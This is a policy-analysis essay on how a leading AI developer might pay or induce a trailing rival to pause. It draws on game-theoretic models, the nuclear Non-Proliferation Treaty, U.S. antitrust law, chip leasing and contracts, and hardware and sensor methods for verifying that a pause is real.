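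A race between two states for a decisive military advantage is closer to a patent race. If only the first state to reach superintelligence gains control, and the leader has no other urgent use for superintelligence, the leader has more time once its rival is clearly out of contention. The comparison fails if each improvement along the way also brings economic or military benefits, because the leader would want those as soon as possible.

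The models differ less on what kind of pause might work. It would have to last, and the leader would have to see it soon after it began. It would also help if the leader had little to gain from extending its lead, or if the follower could threaten to resume if the leader didn't slow down. But a follower can't easily offer a permanent pause while threatening to end it.

Even a permanent pause that works as intended may leave the follower worse off. In the steadily rising risk example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suppose both firms would otherwise race, and the leader starts pacing when the follower stops for good. The follower's payoff falls by 17 percent because the leader's progress keeps eroding the follower's profits. The leader gains about three and a half times as much as the follower loses, so here too it could afford to compensate the follower for pausing.

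## Paying the trailing developer, and whether the leader would keep its side

A leader that wants to pay its rival to stop has to make a safe defeat attractive enough to the rival.

Suppose a trailing developer values a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0.5 and a catastrophe at 0. If it races, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins. If it stops, there is an even chance that the leader slows down enough to cut that risk to 10 percent. Racing is worth 0.48 and stopping is worth 0.425, so the developer races. A payment that raised the value of a safe defeat to 0.565 would make stopping as good as racing. If the leader scores the outcomes in the same way and doesn't mind the delay, its rival's withdrawal is worth 0.13 to it, and the payment would cost it 0.055.

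The benefit has to depend on the trailing developer stopping. If the leader promised the same benefit to any loser, including one that had raced to the end, racing would become more attractive too. The promise would then have to raise the value of a safe defeat to about 0.76, an increase four times as large as the one needed when the benefit depends on stopping.

### What the leader could offer

Money is the simplest offer, and the leader can pay it before the race is over. It suits a company whose investors would rather have cash than a small chance of winning. It would do less for a government that fears domination by the leader, because no sum would protect it from that. The trailing developer could also spend the money on chips and resume the race.

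Shares in the leading company pay more if the leader does well and nothing after a catastrophe, so their owner has a reason to want the leader to be careful. If the value of winning came only from profit, a 10 percent stake would add 0.1 to the value of a safe defeat, which is more than enough in the example. The owner would also have less reason to resume the race, since overtaking the leader would reduce the value of those shares.

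Even a developer with no chance of winning can stay in the race because of what it would lose by not building its own models. Access to the leader's models would replace some of that loss. But the leader could withdraw access overnight, perhaps after the trailing developer had lost the staff it would need to start building models again.

The leader could also promise part of its eventual gains, which could be the most valuable offer because the gains from advanced AI might be enormous. But the leader would owe the payment when it was most powerful and least needed anyone's cooperation.

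A say in how the leader uses its technology, such as a veto over military uses, matters most to a trailing developer that fears what the leader will do. If the veto is believable, it could reassure a government that no amount of money would reassure, but it would also make winning worth less to the leader.

### Why the leader might stop paying

Except for money paid in advance, all these offers rely on the leader keeping its word after the trailing developer has stopped. By then the trailing developer may no longer be able to punish a broken promise.

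Suppose that racing is worth 12 to a trailing company if it starts now, 5 if it first stops for a year and nothing if it stops for two. The leader offers 8 at the end of each year of restraint, so two years would earn the company 16. But by the end of the second year the company is no longer a threat, so the leader has no reason to pay. The company can foresee this and would do better to start racing after one year. The leader can foresee that too, so it has no reason to make the first payment, which would not prevent the race. The company therefore races from the start. Paying the full 16 in advance doesn't help, because the company could take the money and race anyway.

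The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell describe the same problem in war. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Fearon points out that the problem also arises when states bargain over a source of power, such as a strategic hill. A state that gives up the hill in return for a promise is less able to enforce that promise, and so is a trailing developer that gives up its chips.

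*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on using features built into chips to enforce agreements between states, looks for the most stable type of agreement, the one that would give the first state to break it the smallest increase in its chance of winning. Agreements are also more stable if the other state can leave as soon as it detects a breach, and if they greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, since both states then have more to lose. Instead of selling its restraint, a trailing state could threaten to sabotage the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) both discuss this option. A believable threat would also raise the price the trailing state could ask for its restraint.

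### Paying in knowledge

In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader compensate the trailing developer with knowledge instead of money. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

Their model has two states. In each period, a state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has some chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery only it has, and the two states split the benefit if both have it.

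Under the proposed deal, the trailing state does no research. Whenever the leader makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the trailing state an older one that it has already tested. The gap therefore stays the same, and the leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the deal, both act as they would without it, which in most cases means racing.

If the leader pays in cash instead, its lead grows as it keeps making discoveries. The most it would pay to avoid a race steadily falls, and in some cases it can eventually stop paying without provoking one. The deal then unravels backward from the end, as in the example of the trailing company. Sharing knowledge prevents this by keeping the trailing state close enough to resume the race.

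Stafford and Trager found cases in which a deal can work with either cash or knowledge, and others in which only cash works. Only knowledge works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. If discoveries are slow, a trailing state that accepts cash can expect to remain a threat, and so to keep receiving payments, for a long time.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

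A trailing state very close to the leader may prefer to race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is very far behind, the leader may prefer not to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. The table gives solutions to their equations for that example, in units of the cost of one period's research. A negative number means the state would do better to break the deal.

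| Gap | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Trailing state's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 3.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 discoveries | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 discoveries | −0.5 | 5.8 |

A leader that refuses to hand over one discovery keeps a benefit worth 8.6 over time, however large its lead. It then loses 11.7 from the race that follows if it leads by one discovery, but only 8.1 if it leads by three, because a more distant rival is less likely to win.

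Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If the loss is only 1, the trailing state is willing to stop at any gap, but the leader is no longer afraid enough of losing to share anything.

Whether the deal works also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If that value is low, a state that is far enough behind drops out without being paid. If it is somewhat higher, the deal may work only at intermediate gaps, and if it is very high, the deal does not work at any gap. AI already brings in a lot of money at each stage of development, so the last case is a real possibility.

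This means a trailing developer could be making a mistake if it weakens itself before it has a deal. In the example, a state two discoveries behind can sell its restraint to the leader, but if it first falls back by one more, the leader won't buy. The safety model by Armstrong and colleagues has the reverse result, with the trailing team gaining by giving up capability. The results differ because the leader in that model became safer for its own sake, while the leader here has to be willing to give something away.

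In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader does research at the same speed with or without the deal, and the deal reduces the danger because only one state is then causing accidents. Stafford and Trager expect that such a deal would also ease the pressure to neglect safety, but they don't model this effect. The leader could pause without breaching the deal, since it has to share an old discovery only when it makes a new one. The model assumes that shared knowledge causes no accidents. That may be too optimistic for AI, where an older discovery could still help someone build a weapon.

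### When one side cannot check the other

Stafford and Trager also consider a trailing state that can do research in secret. It can't use what it finds without revealing the research, and an accident would expose it, but it might still reach the breakthrough first. For some parameter values, this temptation makes the deal fail. The deal can survive without any way for the leader to check if the breakthrough is far off, or if accidents are likely or harmful enough that cheating isn't worthwhile.

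In another version, the trailing state can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader hands over one old discovery at fixed intervals, whether or not it has made a new one. This can work too, but the deal may collapse if the leader is unlucky and goes so long without progress that its rival catches up and it has nothing left to hand over. A fixed schedule would therefore be awkward for a leader that wanted to pause. With a gap of two discoveries, it could make only two transfers before it lost its lead.

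In each version, only one state loses the ability to check the other. The paper doesn't test the case where neither can check, which might well be the situation between two AI powers. It also doesn't settle how to measure a "discovery", though it suggests the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and countries with nuclear technology agreed to share its peaceful uses. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons today, but only nine have them.

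The negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty fit the model fairly well. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries objected to a permanent division between those with weapons and those without. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. From late 1967 the superpowers revised the draft, and the final version guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology. Countries close to having a bomb could therefore demand concessions from the two leaders and get them.

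Critics dispute both the history and the results. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States did not commit to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that other countries would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help, whatever American officials intended.

The more serious criticism is that civilian help spreads the knowledge needed for a bomb. Several studies have found that countries receiving such help are more likely to pursue weapons. One, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that some countries joined because suppliers made membership a condition of help after India's 1974 nuclear test. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article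 in *Orbis*, describes a continuing debate over whether the arrangement has done more harm than good. American protection also gave many allies a reason not to build their own weapons, so the treaty doesn't explain all of their restraint.

The nuclear powers have a mixed record on their promises under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Civilian nuclear cooperation has continued for more than half a century, perhaps partly because many countries could still build a bomb if it stopped. But the nuclear powers also promised to give up their weapons eventually, without a deadline, and all five still have them. They did better at keeping the promise that other countries could enforce. An AI leader that had won outright would face even less pressure to keep its promises than the nuclear powers did.

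### Promising a share before anyone has won

Companies might find it easier to promise a share of the gains while none of them knows who will win. Under a Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The losing companies may much prefer this to a rival keeping everything, even though the money wouldn't go to them.

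*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The clause has the same effect as reducing enmity, because less depends on who wins, so the leader can take more safety precautions at any given gap.

The table applies their formulas to a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8. It assumes that every company values donated profits 60 percent as much as its own.

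| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Trailing company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 83% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The leader does best by pledging 83 percent of the prize, the smallest share that makes it completely safe. That is most of the prize, but the leader no longer faces a 75 percent risk of disaster. The trailing company gains proportionally even more than the leader, without having to stop or fall further behind.

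Bova and colleagues found that the clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because more companies join it. They also found that companies often have more reason to sign late, when everyone's position is known, than early, before they know their own or each other's capabilities. The researchers conclude that few companies that signed early would want to abandon the clause during the race, although the leader might want to renegotiate it for a smaller share. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be completely safe has no reason to sign.

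These results depend on how much companies value the causes they would donate to. In a typical race between two equally informed companies, with enmity at 0.5, signing away the whole prize early is worthwhile only if they value donated money at least 60 percent as much as money they keep. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs.

The model shows that companies would stay in the agreement until the race ended, but it assumes that the winner would then pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might have enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A clause requiring payment is more believable for a company that becomes very rich but remains subject to the courts than for one that controls superintelligence.

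### What competition law allows

Companies have an advantage over states because they can ask a court to enforce their contracts. But a court won't enforce an illegal contract, and an agreement between competitors to hold back may well be illegal.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a company that pauses on its own runs little risk because it hasn't agreed to anything. A formal agreement to pause could count as a limit on output. The features that would make such an agreement work, such as verification and penalties for breaking it, would also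 help prove that it existed.

Safety may be a weak defence in an antitrust case. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The Court rejected the argument because the law assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

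Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and executives' public remarks. It treats Amodei's essay on pacing as an offer and the reply from OpenAI's Sam Altman as an acceptance. This is only an allegation, but a trailing company that announced a pause and urged the leader to respond could face a similar problem. It would be acting alone, yet the clearer its invitation, the more a leader's response might look like an agreement.

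Paying a rival to stop would be riskier still. The closest precedent comes from medicine, where the maker of a patented drug sometimes pays a competitor to delay a cheaper version. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Federal Trade Commission challenged a deal between Actavis and Solvay, the maker of the testosterone gel AndroGel. Solvay had agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and Actavis had agreed to keep its own version off the market until 2015. The companies said the money was for other services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Supreme Court ruled that such "pay-for-delay" deals can break competition law even when the patent is in force, and that courts should judge them under the rule of reason.

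Solvay could at least argue that it was settling a genuine dispute over its patent. An AI leader that paid a trailing company to stop would usually have no such dispute, so a court would probably treat the deal more harshly. Both AI companies might gain from the deal, but Solvay and Actavis also gained from theirs, at the expense of patients who would otherwise have paid less. The AI companies' customers could likewise complain that the deal made them pay more.

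### Proposals for an exemption

A bill in the United States Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect some agreements between companies to delay or limit the development or release of AI. An agreement's only purpose would have to be reducing certain risks, including weapons development and loss of control over AI. The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department, and if anyone sued, they would have to prove their good faith and purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase those risks overall.

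The bill doesn't mention paying a rival to stop, and its conditions would make that difficult. A trailing company that stopped in return for money or shares would struggle to show that safety was its exclusive purpose. The bill lets companies give each other "assistance", including software, hardware and staff, but the recipient may use it only to deal with the listed risks. A leader could therefore help a rival with safety research, but probably couldn't give it model access as general compensation.

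Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports the bill because guidance from federal agencies would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. Senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill while it was being negotiated (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

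Opponents suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. That suspicion would be especially strong if the market leader were paying a competitor to leave.

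Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Such a law would bind the leader as well as the trailing company, so neither would have to pay the other to hold back.

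## Staying behind after the leader has slowed

A trailing developer can sincerely intend to stay behind, then change its mind once the leader slows down and catching up becomes possible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A leader that expects its rival to use a pause to catch up has good reason not to pause.

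### How strong the temptation is

The two-state model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to measure the temptation to overtake a leader that has slowed. In the model, a win carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and no risk if it paused. A paused state can still win, but pausing lowers its capability by 0.15, on the same scale as the gap between the states. A leader that is 0.1 ahead and pauses alone is therefore effectively 0.05 behind.

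A state's chance of winning depends on this effective lead in the same way as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. In the examples below, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence is 0.1, which is equivalent to a decisiveness of 10. The winner's advantage is 1, so a safe defeat is worth 0. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

Depending on the gap and on C, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

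- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the trailing state races.

Suppose the leader has paused. Let P be the trailing state's chance of winning if it pauses too, and R its chance if it races. A victory is worth 1 to a paused state but only 0.85 − 0.15C, on average, to a racing one. The trailing state therefore stays paused if P is at least R × (0.85 − 0.15C), or

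C ≥ (0.85 − P/R) / 0.15

The same formula, using the leader's own chances, shows when the leader will pause alongside a paused rival. The table gives the thresholds for two gaps.

| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if its rival pauses | C above 0.39 | C above −0.75 |
| Leader pauses even if its rival races | C above 4.31 | C above −0.06 |
| Trailing state pauses if the leader pauses | C above 2.79 | C above 3.93 |
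| Trailing state's chance of winning if both pause | 27% | 5% |
| Trailing state's chance if it races against a paused leader | 62% | 18% |

A threshold below zero means the leader pauses even if it considers a catastrophe no worse than defeat. At a gap of 0.1, both states race if C is below 2.79, are in the Trust world if C is between 2.79 and 4.31, and pause if C is above 4.31. At a gap of 0.3, the leader always pauses, but the trailing state joins it only if C is above 3.93.

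### Why falling further back doesn't remove it

A leader that is 0.3 ahead can pause alone and still be effectively 0.15 ahead, which gives it an 82 percent chance of winning. A rival that resumes poses little threat to it.

Falling back makes racing more attractive to the trailing state relative to staying paused. Racing slightly more than doubles its chance of winning at the smaller gap and almost quadruples it at the larger one. The state also has less to fear from its own recklessness, because it rarely wins and so rarely causes a catastrophe. The potential catastrophe therefore has to be worse to keep the state paused.

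The trailing state's gain from racing against a paused leader eventually shrinks as the gap widens. If C is 2, racing is worth 0.073 more to the trailing state than staying paused at a gap of 0.1, 0.088 more at 0.2, 0.053 more at 0.3 and 0.004 more at 0.6. The model leaves out the cost of racing. A real state would have to pay for chips and electricity and might not race for a gain as small as 0.004, but a leader ahead by 0.6 has little need for reassurance.

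In this model, falling back makes the world safer even if the trailing state gives in to temptation. The next table compares three situations with C at 2.

| Situation | Leader's payoff | Trailing state's payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.1, both race | 0.32 | −0.07 | 15% |
| Gap of 0.3, leader pauses, trailing state races | 0.76 | 0.10 | 2.7% |
| Gap of 0.1, trailing state can't resume, both pause | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0% |

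The trailing state gains by falling back, but it gains twice as much by staying where it is and making itself unable to race. In that case, the leader pauses too, and the trailing state keeps its 27 percent chance of a safe victory.

Reducing the winner's advantage also weakens the trailing state's temptation to resume racing, which falling back does not do. If the advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, the trailing state stays paused at a gap of 0.1 when C is above 1.65, rather than above 2.79. Promising the trailing state a payment or a share of the winner's gains could have this effect, if it believed the promise.

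The model has only two countries, and each chooses once, so a leader can't restart when it sees its rival resume. That makes pausing look more dangerous for the leader than it would be with good monitoring. Roussel and colleagues expect that a joint pause would be harder to sustain with more countries.

### Ways to bind oneself

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people can gain by giving up their own freedom of choice. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't get out of it.

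A trailing developer has several ways to do something similar, which differ mostly in how easily it could reverse them.

| Method | Main cost to the trailing developer | Time needed to undo it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing out chips | Lost computing power, offset by rent | The notice period | The tenant, through the courts |
| Selling chips | Lost computing power, offset by the price | As long as it takes to buy or rent others | Nobody |
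| Giving up staff | Lost expertise | Weeks if the team stays together, perhaps years if it scatters | Nobody |
| Merging with the leader | Independence | Years, if it is possible at all | The merged company's owners |
| Contract with a penalty | Nothing unless it breaks the contract | No time, if it is willing to pay | A court or arbitrator |
| Law | Freedom to change plans | As long as repeal takes | Regulators and courts, for a company |
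| Outside control of chips | Secrecy and independence | As long as it takes to get other chips, unless the controller agrees | The controller |

**Chips.** SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, already leases chips to Anthropic. The contracts are commercial, but they show how quickly a company that handicapped itself by leasing out chips could take them back. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. In June, SpaceX said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 chips, and that after three months either company could leave with 90 days' notice. By October, the companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion and postponed the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another. SpaceX told regulators that if Anthropic left, it could rent the capacity to other customers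 or use it for its own models. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

SpaceX doesn't seem to have been trying to slow the race. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had technical trouble connecting that data centre to its others. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, renting out computing power brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and Musk was sidelining some internal AI projects. That income gives SpaceX a reason to keep renting, which may hold it back more than the contract does. But it had not stopped developing AI. According to its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), it was training Grok 5 at another site, Colossus II.

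Leasing chips to the leader has two drawbacks. The first is that the trailing company could take them back. If SpaceX reclaimed the 325,000 chips for its own use, Anthropic would lose as many as SpaceX gained. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply it and compete with it, could put their own needs first. A leader that depended on a paused rival's chips would have the same worry. The second drawback is that the leader would have more computing power to race with until the rival took the chips back. A trailing company could avoid both problems by leasing its chips to users outside the race, such as hospitals or universities.

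Selling chips is more convincing while they are scarce, because the seller would struggle to replace them. But a company that has sold its own chips can still rent someone else's, so the leader would also need to know about its cloud contracts.

**Staff.** Dismissing a research team would slow a company down, but the researchers may take their knowledge to the leader and speed it up, or to a third developer that then takes the company's place as a pursuer. Moving the whole team to safety work would do more good, though the company could move it back just as easily. Giving up staff will also slow a company less if AI systems take over more of the research.

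A trailing company that merges with the leader has no separate project left to resume, and its owners profit from the leader's success. This is probably the most complete solution for two companies, if competition authorities allow it. The merged company would have more chips and staff than the leader had alone, which it could use to go faster or to do more safety work. Rival states have no real equivalent, although they could pool their AI projects while remaining separate countries.

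**Contracts.** A penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the contract. Suppose Roussel and colleagues' numbers applied to two companies, with C at 2, a gap of 0.1 and a victory worth $1 trillion. Resuming while the leader is paused would be worth $73 billion to the trailing company, so a penalty of $100 billion should be enough. But a company that won the race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts. The penalty would then matter only if the company raced and lost, which happens 38 percent of the time, so it would have to be about $194 billion. Few trailing companies could pay that, so they would have to hand over money or shares in advance.

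Who would receive the penalty also matters. Schelling pointed out that the seller in his example could pay the third party to cancel the bet. In an AI race, the trailing company would be the one paying to cancel. A bank that stood to collect $100 billion would get nothing as long as the company stayed paused, so it might accept $30 billion to tear up the contract. The company would then race and still expect to come out $43 billion ahead. The leader would not accept such an offer, because it would lose about $540 billion if the trailing company raced while the leader was paused. The penalty should therefore go to the leader, although a contract between the two companies may break competition law. Schelling suggested two other remedies, betting with many people or using an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

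**Law.** Schelling noted that American negotiators can hold a firm position when a law limits what they may concede and Congress won't meet in time to change it. A law that forbade a company to train larger models would bind it similarly, since the company couldn't pay to be released, though it could lobby for repeal. A state that binds itself by its own law has no regulator above it to enforce that law. Roussel and colleagues add that governments compete for power at home, and an election every four years gives American leaders reason to favour short-term decisions. A rival would have to trust the next government as well as the present one. A state can also withdraw from a treaty, though that is more embarrassing than repealing its own law.

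A state could also let others control its computing power. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, into monitored facilities. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues want these rules to apply to the United States, China and everyone else, but a trailing state could accept them first.

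Chips might eventually enforce such rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes designs for chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence and stop, or drop to 1 percent of normal performance, when it expires. These designs still need research, and Ansari doubts that many states would accept a switch that gave another country power over their computers. Several governments could share control of the switch, so that large training runs would need approval from all of them, but nobody has built a prototype of that system.

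### Checking that the pause is real

Most of these methods depend on the leader being able to see what its rival is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks for inspectors, who have to check that known data centres are doing only what their owner has declared and that there are no hidden ones. The paper describes six sources of evidence: features built into chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

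**Counting and inspection.** Counting chips is fairly simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a procedure in which inspectors would check each chip's unique identifier against a list and compare the data centre's electricity use with what those chips should need. A large difference could reveal undeclared chips. Ansari rates inspections and power metering as ready to use. A registry that tracked every advanced chip from factory to destruction would need some engineering but no fundamental research.

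Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years.

These checks show where chips are and how much power they use, but a paused company would probably still use its chips to serve customers. The leader would need to know that the company wasn't also training a new model on them.

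**Sensors.** *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested one way to detect training on a chip that is permitted only to answer queries or sit idle. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A program used these recordings to recognize permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In one test, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary queries, and the program caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

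Earlier systems learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Kimpson reports that two of them, also from 2026, identified training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but that one system's detection rate fell as low as 43 percent on a disguise missing from its examples. Kimpson's method needs no examples of cheating, so it is harder to evade with a new disguise.

Its weak point is the original recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the permitted work, the monitor learns to tolerate training. Adding 18 five-second periods of training to 340 of permitted work made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no false alarms on permitted work and still caught undisguised training run as a check, so neither result revealed the problem. Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and did not test an operator who adjusted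 the disguise to evade the monitor. The method is promising, but a leader shouldn't yet risk its lead by relying on it.

**Methods at an earlier stage.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the work on a separate cluster and check whether the results match. The device would have to satisfy both sides, because the owner could try to hide information from it and the inspector could try to use it to steal secrets. Someone would also have to make sure that the building had no hidden communication links.

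*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a way to test whether a chip is busy by giving it timed puzzles, without relying on the manufacturer's security features. This could help confirm that a company had switched its chips off. It would be less useful for checking a company that was still serving customers, because its chips would be busy anyway.

A meter inside each chip that counted its calculations would provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults and did not secure them against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters and another four years to get them into wide use, so they would not be available for a pause that began in 2026.

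Sensors on a large data centre can't show whether researchers have thought of a better training method. Baker and colleagues limit their technical proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a paused developer could still test ideas on smaller machines. If it found a much more efficient method, it could resume from a stronger position than inspectors would expect from its chip count. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies, but their success would depend on how well people lie. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It will probably work better against a company, whose employees can leave, than against a government, which can imprison whistleblowers.

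An honest trailing developer wants the leader to believe it, so it has more reason than a suspicious state to make inspection easy. It can let inspectors record permitted work themselves, on dates they choose. It also has less need to protect its research if it has really given up, though a developer that hopes to resume one day will worry more about inspectors passing its secrets to the leader.

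### Reversible and irreversible pauses

Inspection can show the leader that its rival has resumed development, but it can't prevent that. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with a gap of 0.1 and C at 2, the leader does better to pause if it thinks there is at least a 37 percent chance that its rival will stay paused. If C is 1, the chance must be at least 69 percent. If C is below 0.39, even certainty is not enough. A pause that the trailing state could easily reverse might therefore satisfy a leader that was very afraid of catastrophe, but not one that thought the danger modest.

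An irreversible exit would remove the leader's doubts, but the trailing state would give up much more. In the joint pause, it kept a 27 percent chance of winning. If it gave up its chips for good, it would get the payoff of a safe defeat, which is zero here. That is slightly better than the −0.07 it gets when both race with C at 2. But if C is 1, racing gives it 0.08, so it should refuse to leave. Once it has left, it also can't punish a leader that starts racing again or stops paying.

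A third party could hold the trailing developer's chips and return them only if the leader broke its side of the deal. The trailing developer then couldn't end its pause while the leader kept to the deal. The third party would need to inspect both developers equally closely, and both would have to trust its judgement. It might be hard to find a country that both rivals trusted with hundreds of thousands of chips.

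A long notice period is easier to arrange. Suppose company B is six months behind company A and must give three months' notice to get its chips back. If A has stopped and learns immediately that B has given notice, A has nine months before B can catch up, and it can restart at any time. But if A breaks the deal by resuming first, B can't respond for three months, by which time it is nine months behind. Each month added to the notice period gives A another month's warning and leaves B another month further behind before it can respond.

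## Signals of restraint and the record of company promises

Selling chips and arranging inspections take time, so a trailing developer that wants to reassure the leader will probably start by announcing publicly that it has stopped and intends to stay behind. The leader has little reason to believe this, because a developer that planned to catch up while the leader went slowly would say the same thing.

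### Telling a bluffer from a sincere developer

Suppose a sincere trailing developer values the leader's slowdown at 5, because it makes a catastrophe less likely. A bluffer doesn't care about the risk of catastrophe but values the slowdown at 8, because it plans to resume and overtake the leader. The table shows what each developer would gain if the leader believed it and slowed down.

| What the developer does | Sincere developer's gain | Bluffer's gain |
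|---|---|---|
| Makes a statement | 5 | 8 |
| Makes a statement and spends 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Makes a statement and spends 6 | −1 | 2 |
| Accepts a penalty of 9 if it resumes | 5 | −1 |
| Gives up chips worth 1 to a sincere developer and 9 to a bluffer | 4 | −1 |

Spending money doesn't signal sincerity, because a bluffer would pay any sum that a sincere developer would. Only a bluffer would pay between 5 and 8, so a payment that large should make the leader more suspicious. The penalty works because a sincere developer never expects to pay it. Giving up chips works because a bluffer needs them to overtake the leader, while a developer that has really stopped loses only the income from renting them out or serving customers.

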